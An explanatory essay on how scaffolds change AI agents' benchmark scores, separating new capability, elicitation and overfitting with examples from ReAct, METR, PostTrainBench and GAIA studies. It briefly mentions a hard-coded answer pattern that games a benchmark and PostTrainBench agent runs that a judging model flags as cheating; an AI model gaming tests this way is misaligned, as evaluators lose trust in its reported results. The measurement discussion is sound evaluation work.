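# Distinguishing new capability, elicitation and overfitting when language models are tested with scaffolds

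## What is a scaffold, and why does a higher score not explain itself?

A scaffold is the software around a large language model: the prompts the model receives, the tools it can call, the memory that carries notes from one step to the next, and the control loop that calls it repeatedly until the task ends. The model alone only generates text. It cannot open a file or load a web page, and nothing persists between calls unless another program stores it. People usually call the model and scaffold together an AI agent. Many papers say "harness" instead of "scaffold". Some writers use "scaffold" for the parts that developers assemble before a run and "harness" for the program that executes them. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) points out that agents rebuild much of the scaffold while they run, so the distinction is hard to maintain in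 practice.

Rewriting a scaffold can raise a model's test score by many points without changing the model's weights (the numbers set during training). People use such scores to choose products and to judge how dangerous a model might be, so it matters why a score went up.

Gertler and colleagues divide a scaffold into eight components and illustrate them with an agent that does research in a web browser. Orchestration covers the search plan and the rule for stopping. Context and memory hold the question, the retrieved pages and the working notes. Tool interfaces let the agent search, open pages and extract text from PDFs. Operational knowledge consists of standing instructions, such as a preference for primary sources. Sandboxing confines the agent to certain domains and one project folder, and the permission model requires the user's approval before the agent signs in anywhere or uploads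 a file. Verification checks that the cited pages support the claims. The runtime saves progress, retries failed page requests and ends the run at a time limit. Any of these components can change a score. For example, a rule that reloads a page after a failed request will turn some failures into successes without any change to the model or the prompt. *MedicalHarness* (2026) gives a shorter definition with much the same scope: a scaffold determines what the model sees, how its actions take effect, and when the run ends.

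### The simplest scaffold, on one task

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) described a loop that most agents still run in some form, according to *Finding the Right Fit* (2026). The name combines "reasoning" and "acting". The model generates a short thought and then an action in a fixed format. The scaffold runs the action, adds the result to the text so far, and calls the model again on the extended text.

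For questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, Yao and colleagues allowed three actions. "Search" returns the first five sentences of an article, "lookup" returns the next sentence that contains a given phrase, and "finish" submits an answer. One of their questions asks for the elevation range of the area into which the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends. The run goes like this:

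1. A thought sets out the plan: find the orogeny, then the area, then its elevation. The action searches for "Colorado orogeny", and the result explains only that this was an episode of mountain building in and around Colorado.
2. The next thought notes that the eastern sector is still missing. A lookup of "eastern sector" returns a sentence that places it in the High Plains.
3. A search for "High Plains" returns a notice that the name has two meanings.
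4. A search for the High Plains in the United States returns a passage with the range, about 1,800 to 7,000 feet.
5. The finish action submits that range.

Yao and colleagues wrote this run by hand. It is one of six worked examples they put in the prompt for the model to imitate, so the examples are also part of the scaffold.

### What a benchmark score counts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for grading them. Each run at a task is usually called an attempt, though Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls it a trial. Because a model's output varies between runs, a system may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The same guide points out that testing an agent always tests the model and scaffold together.

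Attempts cost money, and the usual unit is the token, a word or a piece of a word. Inference compute is the computation that goes into running a model, as opposed to training it, and tokens are a rough measure of it. In a loop like ReAct the count grows faster than the number of steps, since each call sends the whole history again. (Providers can store and reuse the repeated part, and then the bill grows more slowly than the raw count.)

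This literature often uses two measures of success. Pass@1 is the share of tasks a system solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts. Pass@k can be much higher. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested OpenAI's early programming model Codex on 164 short Python problems. It solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

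Their way of estimating pass@k is still the standard one. For each problem they generate n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. The estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. This is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, include a correct one. If one attempt in four is correct, pass@2 comes to 1 − 3/6, or 50%. The average over all problems is the score.

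Pass@k assumes that someone can tell which attempt is correct. Chen and colleagues compare it to a choice made by an oracle that has already seen the tests. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of problems with a single attempt. With a hundred attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when the tests selected the answer, but only 44.5% when the model's own confidence did. A user without an answer key gets something like the 44.5%. A system that makes five attempts and submits the majority answer has no answer key either, so its score belongs under pass@1, though it uses five times the compute.

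It also matters which tasks the developers saw. The search set is the set of tasks on which they (or an automatic procedure) designed, tuned or selected the scaffold. A held-out set contains tasks from the same benchmark that were not used in that work. *HarnessCompass* (2026), for example, used 50 of the 500 software-repair tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified as its search set and the other 450 only for evaluation. A transfer test goes further by running the finished scaffold, unchanged, on another benchmark, another family of tasks or another model.

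Many papers do not separate the tasks used to develop a scaffold from the tasks used to score it. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) uses the same 89 command-line tasks for search and for the final score because the benchmark is, it argues, too small and too expensive to split. *HarnessX* (2026) reports all its gains on the tasks that shaped the scaffold, and says so. Cost is a fair reason to reuse tasks, but it does not make the resulting score any easier to interpret. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object that the practice breaks the ordinary rule of keeping training and test data apart.

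### Three readings of a gain

Suppose a new scaffold beats a baseline, a simple, general scaffold used for comparison. The system may have gained a new capability, meaning that it solves fresh tasks the same model would not solve with a good general scaffold and an equal budget. Or the new scaffold may have brought out what the model could already do, through more attempts, longer runs or a clearer prompt, which evaluators call elicitation. Or the developers may have overfitted the scaffold to the benchmark, so that its advantage depends on features of those tasks and disappears when those features change.

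All three can appear as a higher score. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from scaffolds that a program had rewritten automatically. One scaffold might sample five answers and take the majority, while another might contain a hard-coded answer pattern that happened to recur in the search set. The gains can look alike, but only the voting scaffold gives a customer better answers, at a higher price. The paper divides gains into overfitting, extra compute and improvement that generalises. These categories are close to the three readings but not identical, because an improvement that generalises may be a better prompt or a new ability.

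ReAct was an early example of a gain whose source was disputed. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, Yao and colleagues reported that Google's model PaLM-540B succeeded in 71% of games with the best of six prompts, against 45% for the best prompt without the written thoughts. They attributed the gain to combining reasoning with acting. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed the performance instead to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the test tasks, and found that even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could reduce it. The original set-up is consistent with this explanation, since each prompt contained two solved games of the same type as the one being tested.

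### An invented example

In this invented example, a team has a baseline scaffold that solves 40% of a 200-task benchmark. The team builds a new scaffold and tunes it on the same tasks. The new scaffold solves 58% of them but uses five times as many tokens. The team then runs two checks. First, it gives the baseline five attempts per task and takes a majority vote, so that the baseline uses as many tokens as the new scaffold. Second, it reruns everything on 200 new tasks of equal difficulty.

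| System (invented data) | Tokens per task | Original 200 tasks | New 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, one attempt | 1× | 40% | 40% |
| Baseline, vote over five attempts | 5× | 50% | 50% |
| New scaffold | 5× | 58% | 53% |

The reported gain is 18 points. Voting with the old scaffold gains 10 of them, so extra compute could produce those without any new design. Another 5 are lost on the new tasks, where the new scaffold drops from 58% to 53%. That leaves 3 points over the old scaffold's 50% with voting, or six tasks out of 200.

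The new scaffold's lead of 53% to 50% on 200 tasks amounts to only six tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool, so every score carries a sampling error. The standard error of a pass rate p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 3.5 points for each of these scores. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the interval for the new scaffold's true advantage runs from about −7 to +13 points. The team would need about 2,100 tasks for the interval around an observed 3-point gap to exclude zero.

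A more precise estimate is possible without new tasks, because both systems ran on the same 200 and the tasks that are hard for one are mostly hard for the other. Miller therefore recommends computing the difference in score on each task and taking the standard error of those differences. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls from 5 points to about 3.5. The interval then runs from roughly −4 to +10, which still includes zero. Averaging several attempts per task would remove some more noise. However, related tasks, such as several questions about one passage, provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. Miller found that accounting for this made the standard error up to three times as large on some real benchmarks.

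The same arithmetic applies to the rest of the split. The 5 points lost between two sets of 200 tasks also have a standard error of about 5, so the team cannot be sure that it overfitted at all. The 10 points from voting are about two standard errors, which is barely significant on the unpaired calculation. Only the full 18 points are well outside the noise. So the team knows that the new system beats the old one on the tasks it was tuned on, and has decent evidence that compute accounts for a good part of the gain. The exact division into 10, 5 and 3 is much less certain than it looks in a table.

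Suppose the team finds several thousand more tasks and the 3-point gain holds up. It could come from a line in the new prompt that reminds the model to check its answer before submitting, which it could always do. It could also come from a tool that reads a file format the baseline could not open, and the table would be the same in either case. Most people would call the reminder elicitation. Researchers disagree about whether the tool gives a new capability to the model or only to the system, which is a matter of definition.

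### An early measurement

The idea that a finished model can still improve a good deal predates the current wave of scaffold research. Davidson and colleagues (2023) used the name "post-training enhancements" for techniques such as web browsing, prompts that ask for step-by-step thinking, further training on selected data, and agent programs like AutoGPT. These techniques mattered for safety testing because an evaluation would understate a model's danger if outsiders could later add a lot of capability to it.

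In 2024 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do autonomously, tried to measure this. It assembled 195 tasks, such as repairing a broken server, building a small web service and answering difficult science questions. It excluded any tasks that its staff had used while developing their agents. Each run could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point success rates had levelled off.

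METR first tested successive versions of GPT-4 in its most basic scaffold, which offered only a command line and Python. The raw model, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version succeeded on 30%. METR gives the gain as 26 points (the rounded rates differ by 25) and compares it to the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Because the scaffold stayed the same, this gain came from the new weights. METR then kept the June version and improved the agent around it, adding browsing and file-editing tools and finally a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that picked the best of eight proposed actions at every step. The success rate rose by 8 points to 38%, an increase that was not statistically significant.

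METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model much once it has been competently trained as an agent. The data support a weaker conclusion, because each of the two scores has a margin of 6 points either way. If we treat the scores as independent, the true effect of the agent work could be anywhere from zero to about 16 points. METR also listed reasons the result could be off in either direction. It had chosen some tasks because a similar agent could solve a few of them, which may exaggerate differences between agents, and it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. It could also train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public interface, and full access to the weights might have produced larger gains.

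The figures describe models from 2023 and are weak evidence about present ones. METR has since studied how the choice of scaffold affects its measure of how long a task AI systems can complete, and Gundlach, Brown and colleagues have found large effects in newer models that vary by model and benchmark. A smaller result from the 2024 study is more relevant today. GPT-4 did noticeably worse in two well-known open-source agents, AutoGPT and a ready-made version of ReAct, than in METR's own two-tool script. A new scaffold that had beaten only AutoGPT might therefore have had no advantage over that script.

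## When does a scaffold give a model a new capability, and when does it bring out an old one?

The invented example in the last section ended with a tool that opens a file format the baseline could not read. The whole system can do more with that tool, and a test on fresh files will confirm the gain. Anything we learn about the model from using the tool was already true before the tool was written.

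The border between model and scaffold is partly a convention. Even without tools, a language model needs software that splits text into tokens and a rule for choosing each next token from the probabilities the model computes. A commercial chatbot adds hidden instructions and content filters. Some philosophers who have analysed model capabilities suggest that whatever stays fixed in every test of a model should count as part of it. By that rule, a search tool that evaluators switch on and off belongs to the scaffold. If customers can only use a model inside one elaborate scaffold, the two together count, for those customers, as a different model.

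### Competence and performance

Claims about what a model could do all along depend on linguists' and psychologists' distinction between competence and performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student does well by cheating or knows the material but fails from nerves.

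A benchmark measures only performance, so it can lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate a model's ability. Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers question high scores far more than low ones. Yet a model can fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. Hu and Frank, whose work they cite, asked models which of two sentences was better English, and separately compared the probabilities the models assigned to each. The probabilities often showed more knowledge of grammar than the answers did, because answering a question about grammar is a separate skill. A low limit on reasoning tokens can also hide an ability, since a model may fail a problem under that limit and solve it under a higher one. A scaffold can change both the form of the question and the token limit.

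We can just as easily construct a case where a model succeeds without the capability being tested. A model told to answer 96 to every question will get 41 + 55 right, but this isn't evidence that it can add. The scaffold with a hard-coded answer pattern, described earlier, succeeds in the same way.

According to an old idea in philosophy, a person can do something if they would succeed if they tried. Philosophers have adapted this idea to language models, which may not try to do anything in the ordinary sense. In their version, a model can add if, under some conditions (a prompt, a sampling rule, a scaffold), it reliably gets sums right whenever adding is the best explanation of its output. An evaluator can test whether adding is the best explanation by changing the question in ways that should and should not affect the sum. Replacing 41 with 42 should change the answer, so a model that answers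 96 to everything fails the test. Writing "plus" instead of "+" should not change it.

This account explains how a better prompt can raise a score without changing the ability, since "some conditions" already included the better prompt. For scaffolds, someone also has to decide how much help those conditions may include. If any scaffold is allowed, one that contains a calculator gives every model the ability to add. The checks will not detect this, because the answers will vary correctly with the numbers.

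Millière and Rathkopf recount a dispute over whether language models can draw analogies. The models do well on letter puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell found that performance fell when they shuffled the alphabet, and concluded that the models lack a general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. On that view, the interpreter removes an obstacle to using an ability the models already had. But a researcher who wanted to measure counting would say that the interpreter supplied the ability being tested. Both descriptions fit the same run, so whether the tool adds a capability depends on which capability the researcher wants to measure.

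An experiment can help show whether a scaffold adds a new capability or brings out an old one. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which deals with models that process images as well as text, measures a skill without help, with correct results from the preceding steps, and with false results from those steps. If the correct results greatly improve performance, the trouble lay in the earlier steps. A similar test for a file-reading tool is to paste the file's contents into the baseline's prompt as text. If the baseline then solves the tasks, the model could already do everything the tasks require except open the file.

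Performance on a single task is poor evidence of whether a scaffold added a capability or brought out an old one. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that one failure may come from an unlucky sample, ambiguous wording or a fault in the program that reads the answer, and it defines capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar tasks. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires average performance that stays well above a baseline and survives small rewordings. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity during a run) can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. This distinction works well for prompts but doesn't clearly cover an interpreter, which neither prompts nor trains the model.

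### Does the plain model ever succeed?

A common test for a latent ability is to give the same model many attempts at the task in the simplest scaffold that lets it try. If some attempts succeed, success was already possible and the new scaffold has made it more frequent. A system's coverage is the share of tasks it solves at least once.

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with chance p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with chance (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

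pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance per attempt (p) | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

If a scaffold raises p from 1% to 30% on every task in a benchmark, the gain counts as elicitation under the coverage test, because with a thousand attempts per task the model would solve almost every task with or without the scaffold. With only one attempt per task, the score rises from 1% to 30%, which can look as if the model has learned something.

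Lucky guesses can distort the test's result. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a program that picks at random has a pass@16 of 99%. Free-form answers are harder to guess, but a model can still reach a correct number by bad reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked for this by hand on maths problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. Their plain model had 25 such problems on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and it solved 24 of them by valid reasoning at least once. On AIME 2024, a much harder American competition, it did so for five out of six, leaving aside one ambiguous case. They regard programming tasks as safer, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests.

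A task that a model never solves in a limited number of attempts may be one that it solves only rarely. If p is the chance of success on each attempt, setting (1 − p)^k equal to 0.05 gives the largest p compatible, at 95% confidence, with k failures in a row. This limit is about 4.6% for 64 attempts and 1.2% for 256. Even after 256 failures, we can conclude at that confidence level only that the model solves the task less than about once in 85 attempts, not that it cannot solve it.

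Allowing unlimited attempts would not fix the test, because a language model normally gives every token some probability, however small, so it has some chance of producing any finite text. So does a program that picks tokens at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that program would produce a given ten-token answer about once in 10^50 attempts, and nobody would credit it with the ability to answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore sets two thresholds on p, the probability of success. Below a tiny value ε, success is practically impossible, and above a larger value δ, the model solves the task reliably. Tasks between the two thresholds are ones the model solves occasionally. Where to put the thresholds depends on how the result will be used. An evaluator who needs an upper bound on risk may care about a one-in-a-thousand success that a customer would ignore.

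Coverage also assumes that someone can recognise the correct attempt, as the earlier Codex figures showed. If a model gives the right answer in 10% of attempts and the same wrong answer in 40%, a majority vote does not help. A scaffold that adds a reliable checker will turn this failure into a success for the user, but the coverage test still counts the gain as elicitation. That is defensible as a description of the model, but checking the answers may have been the hard part of the work.

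Long tasks create the opposite problem. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If a scaffold raises the success rate per step to 90%, perhaps by rerunning steps that fail, the model completes the task 12% of the time. The plain model would not succeed in any realistic number of attempts, so under the coverage test the improvement counts as a new capability, even though the model could already do every step.

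### What a code interpreter adds

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, offer two proofs that a model with a code interpreter can produce strictly more than the same model without one. They argue that the interpreter does more than make the model succeed more often at problems it could already solve.

One proof concerns what they call empirical support, the set of outputs that a system produces with at least some fixed probability ε. (Plain support includes everything with a probability above zero, and so runs into the random-token problem.) It goes as follows:

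1. A model with a tool can ignore the tool, so it can still write any text that the model alone can write.
2. Take a task whose solution requires the output of a random oracle, an idealised function that assigns each new input a random string of m bits and returns the same string whenever that input recurs.
3. With the oracle as a tool, the model calls it and copies the result. Without it, the model has to guess, and succeeds with chance 2^(−m).
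4. A solution that has probability p with the tool therefore has probability p × 2^(−m) without it. For m = 256 the second factor is about 10^(−77). Any ε between the two probabilities puts the solution inside the empirical support of one system and outside that of the other.

Step 1 shows that a text-only solution keeps a probability above zero when the tool is available. The theorem needs slightly more than this, because that probability could fall below ε if the system tends to call the tool. A more practical objection is that few real tasks involve a random oracle. A program follows rules, and a model could in principle work through those rules in writing, given enough length.

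Lin and Xu address this in their other proof with a token budget. They count all outputs that solve a problem by the same algorithm as one strategy. A strategy is in the feasible support for a budget B if the system can produce at least one of those outputs in no more than B tokens, including the prompt, the generated text and everything sent to or from the tool. A Python loop that checks every number up to ten million takes a few dozen tokens, while the same search in words takes at least one statement per number. If an algorithm's written-out version grows with the size of the input, then for any budget, some input is large enough that the written-out version exceeds the budget but the program still fits.

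In one of their examples, the model must count the pairs (m, n), with m and n up to 100, for which a polygon with m sides of length a and n sides of length b can be inscribed in a circle of radius a + b. The model first reasons in text and reduces the geometry to an equation in one unknown. It then writes a short program that tests the equation for all 10,000 pairs, and submits the count the program returns. The model does the reduction itself, but checking 10,000 pairs in prose would exceed any ordinary token limit.

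The budget argument seems right for tasks of this kind, with two qualifications. It applies to the model and interpreter together, and adding the interpreter doesn't change how capable the weights are. It also counts only tokens, not the interpreter's own computation, so an equal token budget is not quite the same as equal compute.

No proof can show how many benchmark tasks are like this, so Lin and Xu ran an experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,000 maths problems with Python available. They then compared it with a text-only version on two years of AIME problems and 512 hard problems from the Omni-MATH collection.

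| Benchmark | Text only, pass@1 | With Python, pass@1 | Text only, pass@256 | With Python, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH, 512 problems | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the leads at 256 attempts amount to two and three problems. The Omni-MATH result is stronger. Python's lead there hardly shrinks between one attempt and 256, whereas it would shrink if Python only made existing successes more frequent. Within 256 attempts, the model solved 15.4% of the problems only with Python and 1.8% only without it. But the text-only model still gained 2.6 points between 128 and 256 attempts, so it could probably solve some of the 15.4% with more attempts.

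Lin and Xu also tested whether Python helped only with calculation. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well a standard algorithm suits each problem. The lead from using Python was largest on the most algorithmic problems, but it was still about 9 points on the least algorithmic ones at 256 attempts.

The main weakness of the comparison is that it changes two things at once. The system with Python had gone through reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs), while the text-only system in these curves appears to be Qwen3-8B without that training. Some of the lead could therefore come from the new weights. Testing the same weights with and without the interpreter would separate the two effects.

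### Attempts and depth

The coverage test has been prominent in a similar dispute about whether training adds new abilities or makes old ones more reliable. Yue and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and the training reinforces the correct ones. They compared base models with their trained versions on maths, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve almost all the problems that the trained model could solve.

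They concluded that this training makes good reasoning more frequent but does not create new reasoning, and that it may even narrow the range of problems the model can solve. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, raised coverage at every number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite about reinforcement learning.

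These models answered in a single text, without interacting with anything. An agent can also be limited in the number of rounds in which it acts and sees a result. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, define PASS@(k,T) as the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use at most T rounds. They estimate it separately for each T with the formula from Chen and colleagues, and when T is 0 it is the same as ordinary pass@k. In their motivating example, an agent must find the nationality of a certain film's director. It has to search for the film to learn the director's name before it can search for the director. They argue that an agent limited to one search per attempt cannot make up for this with more attempts.

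They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small Alibaba model, on 200 questions with a search tool, and tested it on 100 two-step questions of this kind. The tool searched ten paragraphs per question. The table shows how many questions each version answered at least once in 64 attempts.

| Search rounds allowed (T) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
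| 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 67 | 71 |
| 2 | 76 | 80 |
| 3 | 76 | 78 |
| 5 | 77 | 81 |

With five rounds and one attempt, the base model scored slightly higher than the trained model, at 36% against 34%. The trained model overtook it at around four attempts and led by four questions at 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the reverse pattern. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning does expand what an agent can do on tasks where one search must build on another.

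The evidence for that is weak. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, and if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. On maths problems without tools, a version trained to imitate expert searches also solved five more problems than the base model, but the paper treats gaps of up to five points there as no systematic difference. Some of the five gained questions may not have been new, because a question that the base model answers correctly in 2% of attempts has a 27% chance of going unsolved in all 64. The paper's explanation, that training shifted probability among strategies the base model already had, also suggests this. Such a shift can raise a very low success rate to a noticeable one, but it cannot raise a rate of zero. The contrast between the two kinds of training is better supported. On the two-step questions,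 the model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine that the imitation-trained model did not, and the imitation-trained model solved one that the other did not.

Both studies change the weights and compare the models within the same scaffold, so they are evidence about training, but they contribute a test to the study of scaffolds. Only the base-model column above comes close to a scaffold experiment, since the weights stay the same while the number of searches grows. One search raised the model's score from 3 questions to 67, a second search added nine, and three more added one. The score of 67 counts against the claim that a single search can never be enough. Perhaps the model already knew or could guess the missing link in many of these questions. The first search helped so much because it supplied facts that the model did not reliably produce by itself.

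### A decision table

The tests so far suggest four questions to ask about a gain:

- Does it survive on new tasks?
- Does a general baseline reach it at equal compute?
- Does the plain model ever succeed, given many attempts and a perfect judge of its answers?
- Who supplied what the plain model lacked: the model itself, the designer (including any tool the designer added), or a stronger model?

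The plain model in the third question can succeed where the baseline in the second fails, because only the baseline has to choose its own answer and keep to the budget.

| Survives on new tasks? | Baseline reaches it at equal compute? | Plain model ever succeeds? | Who supplied the missing part? | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any answer | Any answer | Designer, from the search set | Benchmark overfitting |
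| Yes | Yes | Yes | Model | Elicitation through extra compute |
| Yes | No | Yes, rarely | Model | Elicitation through better design |
| Yes | No | No | Model, after a tool removed an obstacle | New capability of the system; the model had most of it already |
| Yes | No | No | Designer | New capability of the system, none of the model |
| Yes | No | No | Stronger model | Ability borrowed from the stronger model |

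More than one label can apply to the same scaffold. For example, a checklist might raise success on new tasks from 5% to 40%, while voting with the same compute gains nothing because a wrong answer is more common than the right one. This is elicitation because the ability was already in the model, which succeeded once in 20 attempts without the checklist. It also meets the opening section's definition of a new capability, because a good general scaffold with an equal budget does not produce the same gain. A scaffold can also combine parts that fit different labels, such as a vote that helps everywhere and a hint that only helps on the search set.

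The three labels also don't cover every case. A gain may be due to chance, as the 3-point gain in the invented example could have been. It may come from fixing the program that reads the answers, so that tasks the system was already solving are now marked correct. It may also come from expert knowledge that the designer wrote into the prompt. If that knowledge applies to any new task in the field, the scaffold is not overfitted, but the knowledge came from the designer, not the model. In the extreme case, the scaffold solves the task in ordinary code and never calls the model.

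## How far do scores move when only the scaffold changes?

Several recent studies have run the same models in more than one scaffold. One found no difference distinguishable from noise. In another test, one model scored 55% in one scaffold and over 99% in another at the same reasoning setting.

### The vendors' own scaffolds

Anthropic and OpenAI each supply a coding scaffold tuned to the company's own models. Anthropic's is Claude Code and OpenAI's is Codex. In February 2026, METR checked whether these scaffolds outperform its own general ones, ReAct and Triframe. It measured each system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with earlier measurements of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

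ReAct is the loop described in the opening section. In Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy before each action, several agents propose actions in parallel, and several others rate the proposals. Only the highest-rated action runs. Codex is a simple loop with a more sophisticated file editor, and Claude Code is a loop that can start extra agents to search code or plan. Both vendor scaffolds have far more elaborate prompts than METR's, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

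Neither scaffold was clearly better in either comparison. METR recalculated the time horizons on bootstrap samples, which are random redraws from the original results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, essentially a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. This favors Triframe, but the difference would be significant in a conventional two-sided test only if Codex's share were below 2.5%. A moderate difference in either direction could still exist, and METR concludes only that the choice of scaffold doesn't make a huge difference for these two models.

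METR compared each vendor scaffold with whichever of its own two scaffolds had done better with that model in preliminary runs, which was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. It also read transcripts from tasks where the vendor scaffolds did much worse than its own, and corrected some scores where correct answers had been marked wrong because of a stray space or line break. Any bias from this check would have favoured the vendor scaffolds.

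Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 had 16 million in every scaffold. Claude Code's results had not clearly levelled off by the limit, so METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. METR did not repeat the Codex runs with a larger budget. It also notes that its adaptations of both vendor scaffolds were "rough around the edges", and that GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model made for Codex, might have done better in Codex than plain GPT-5.

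Some failures arose because Claude Code and Codex are designed for interactive use, and METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by writing a report and offering to do more "if you want". In one task that allowed only a few queries to a function, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used most of them on a script that didn't print the results.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference for one OpenAI model. In this benchmark, an agent has ten hours on one GPU to raise the score of a small language model on a given test. The small model has had only its initial training. The agent's score is a weighted average over four small models and seven tests. The paper compared the vendors' scaffolds with OpenCode, an open-source scaffold that works with models from many companies.

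| Model | Vendor's scaffold, three runs (± standard deviation) | OpenCode, one run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 19.7 ± 2.5 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 ± 2.4 | 14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 ± 4.5 | 17.3 |

Only the first row shows a clear difference. Gemini's gap is about 1.3 standard deviations, and it depends on a single OpenCode run.

The small models score 7.5 before the agent does anything, so GPT-5.1 Codex Max achieved almost nothing in OpenCode. It improved on the starting models in only one of the seven tests. This looks more like repeated failure to deliver a working result than slightly weaker skills. Rank and colleagues also assign the starting score to any run in which a judging model detects cheating, and the averages don't show how often that happened.

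METR had tried GPT-5.1 Codex Max in Codex for an earlier report and seen no major improvement over its own scaffolds. The comparison is loose because the two sets of tasks are very different, but it suggests that much of the 12-point gap reflects how badly the model works with OpenCode, and that Codex may have no special advantage over a competent alternative.

### Three scaffolds on the same questions

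*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is a more systematic comparison, with predictions registered in advance. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models, with their reasoning modes switched off, answered 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts per question.

One scaffold was a standard ReAct loop. Another, Planner-Actor-Rater, had three roles: a planner split up the task, an actor carried out the parts with tools, and a rater reviewed progress and could ask for a revision. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model first wrote a complete plan without tools, then carried it out from a fresh prompt containing the plan.

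The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. A fault in Anthropic's interface broke many attempts by the Claude models, mostly in the two planning scaffolds, so the gaps for those models depend on how we treat the broken attempts.

| Model | Level 1, broken attempts left out | Level 2, broken attempts left out | Level 2, broken attempts counted as wrong |
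|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The largest gap is 28 points, for Opus, which answered 84% of the Level 2 questions in Planner-Actor-Rater and 56% in ReAct. Counting the broken attempts as wrong halves the gap but understates the planning scaffolds' performance. Excluding those attempts may overstate it, because the fault occurred when a web page request returned an error code, and attempts that run into such errors may be harder than average.

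The tools also differed. ReAct had an interactive browser but no text editor, while both planning scaffolds had web search and a text editor. In Starace's regression, Opus gained almost the same amount over ReAct from either planning scaffold (1.20 and 1.29 in log-odds). The different tools could therefore account for a good part of Opus's 28 points, and so could the planning step that both planning scaffolds share.

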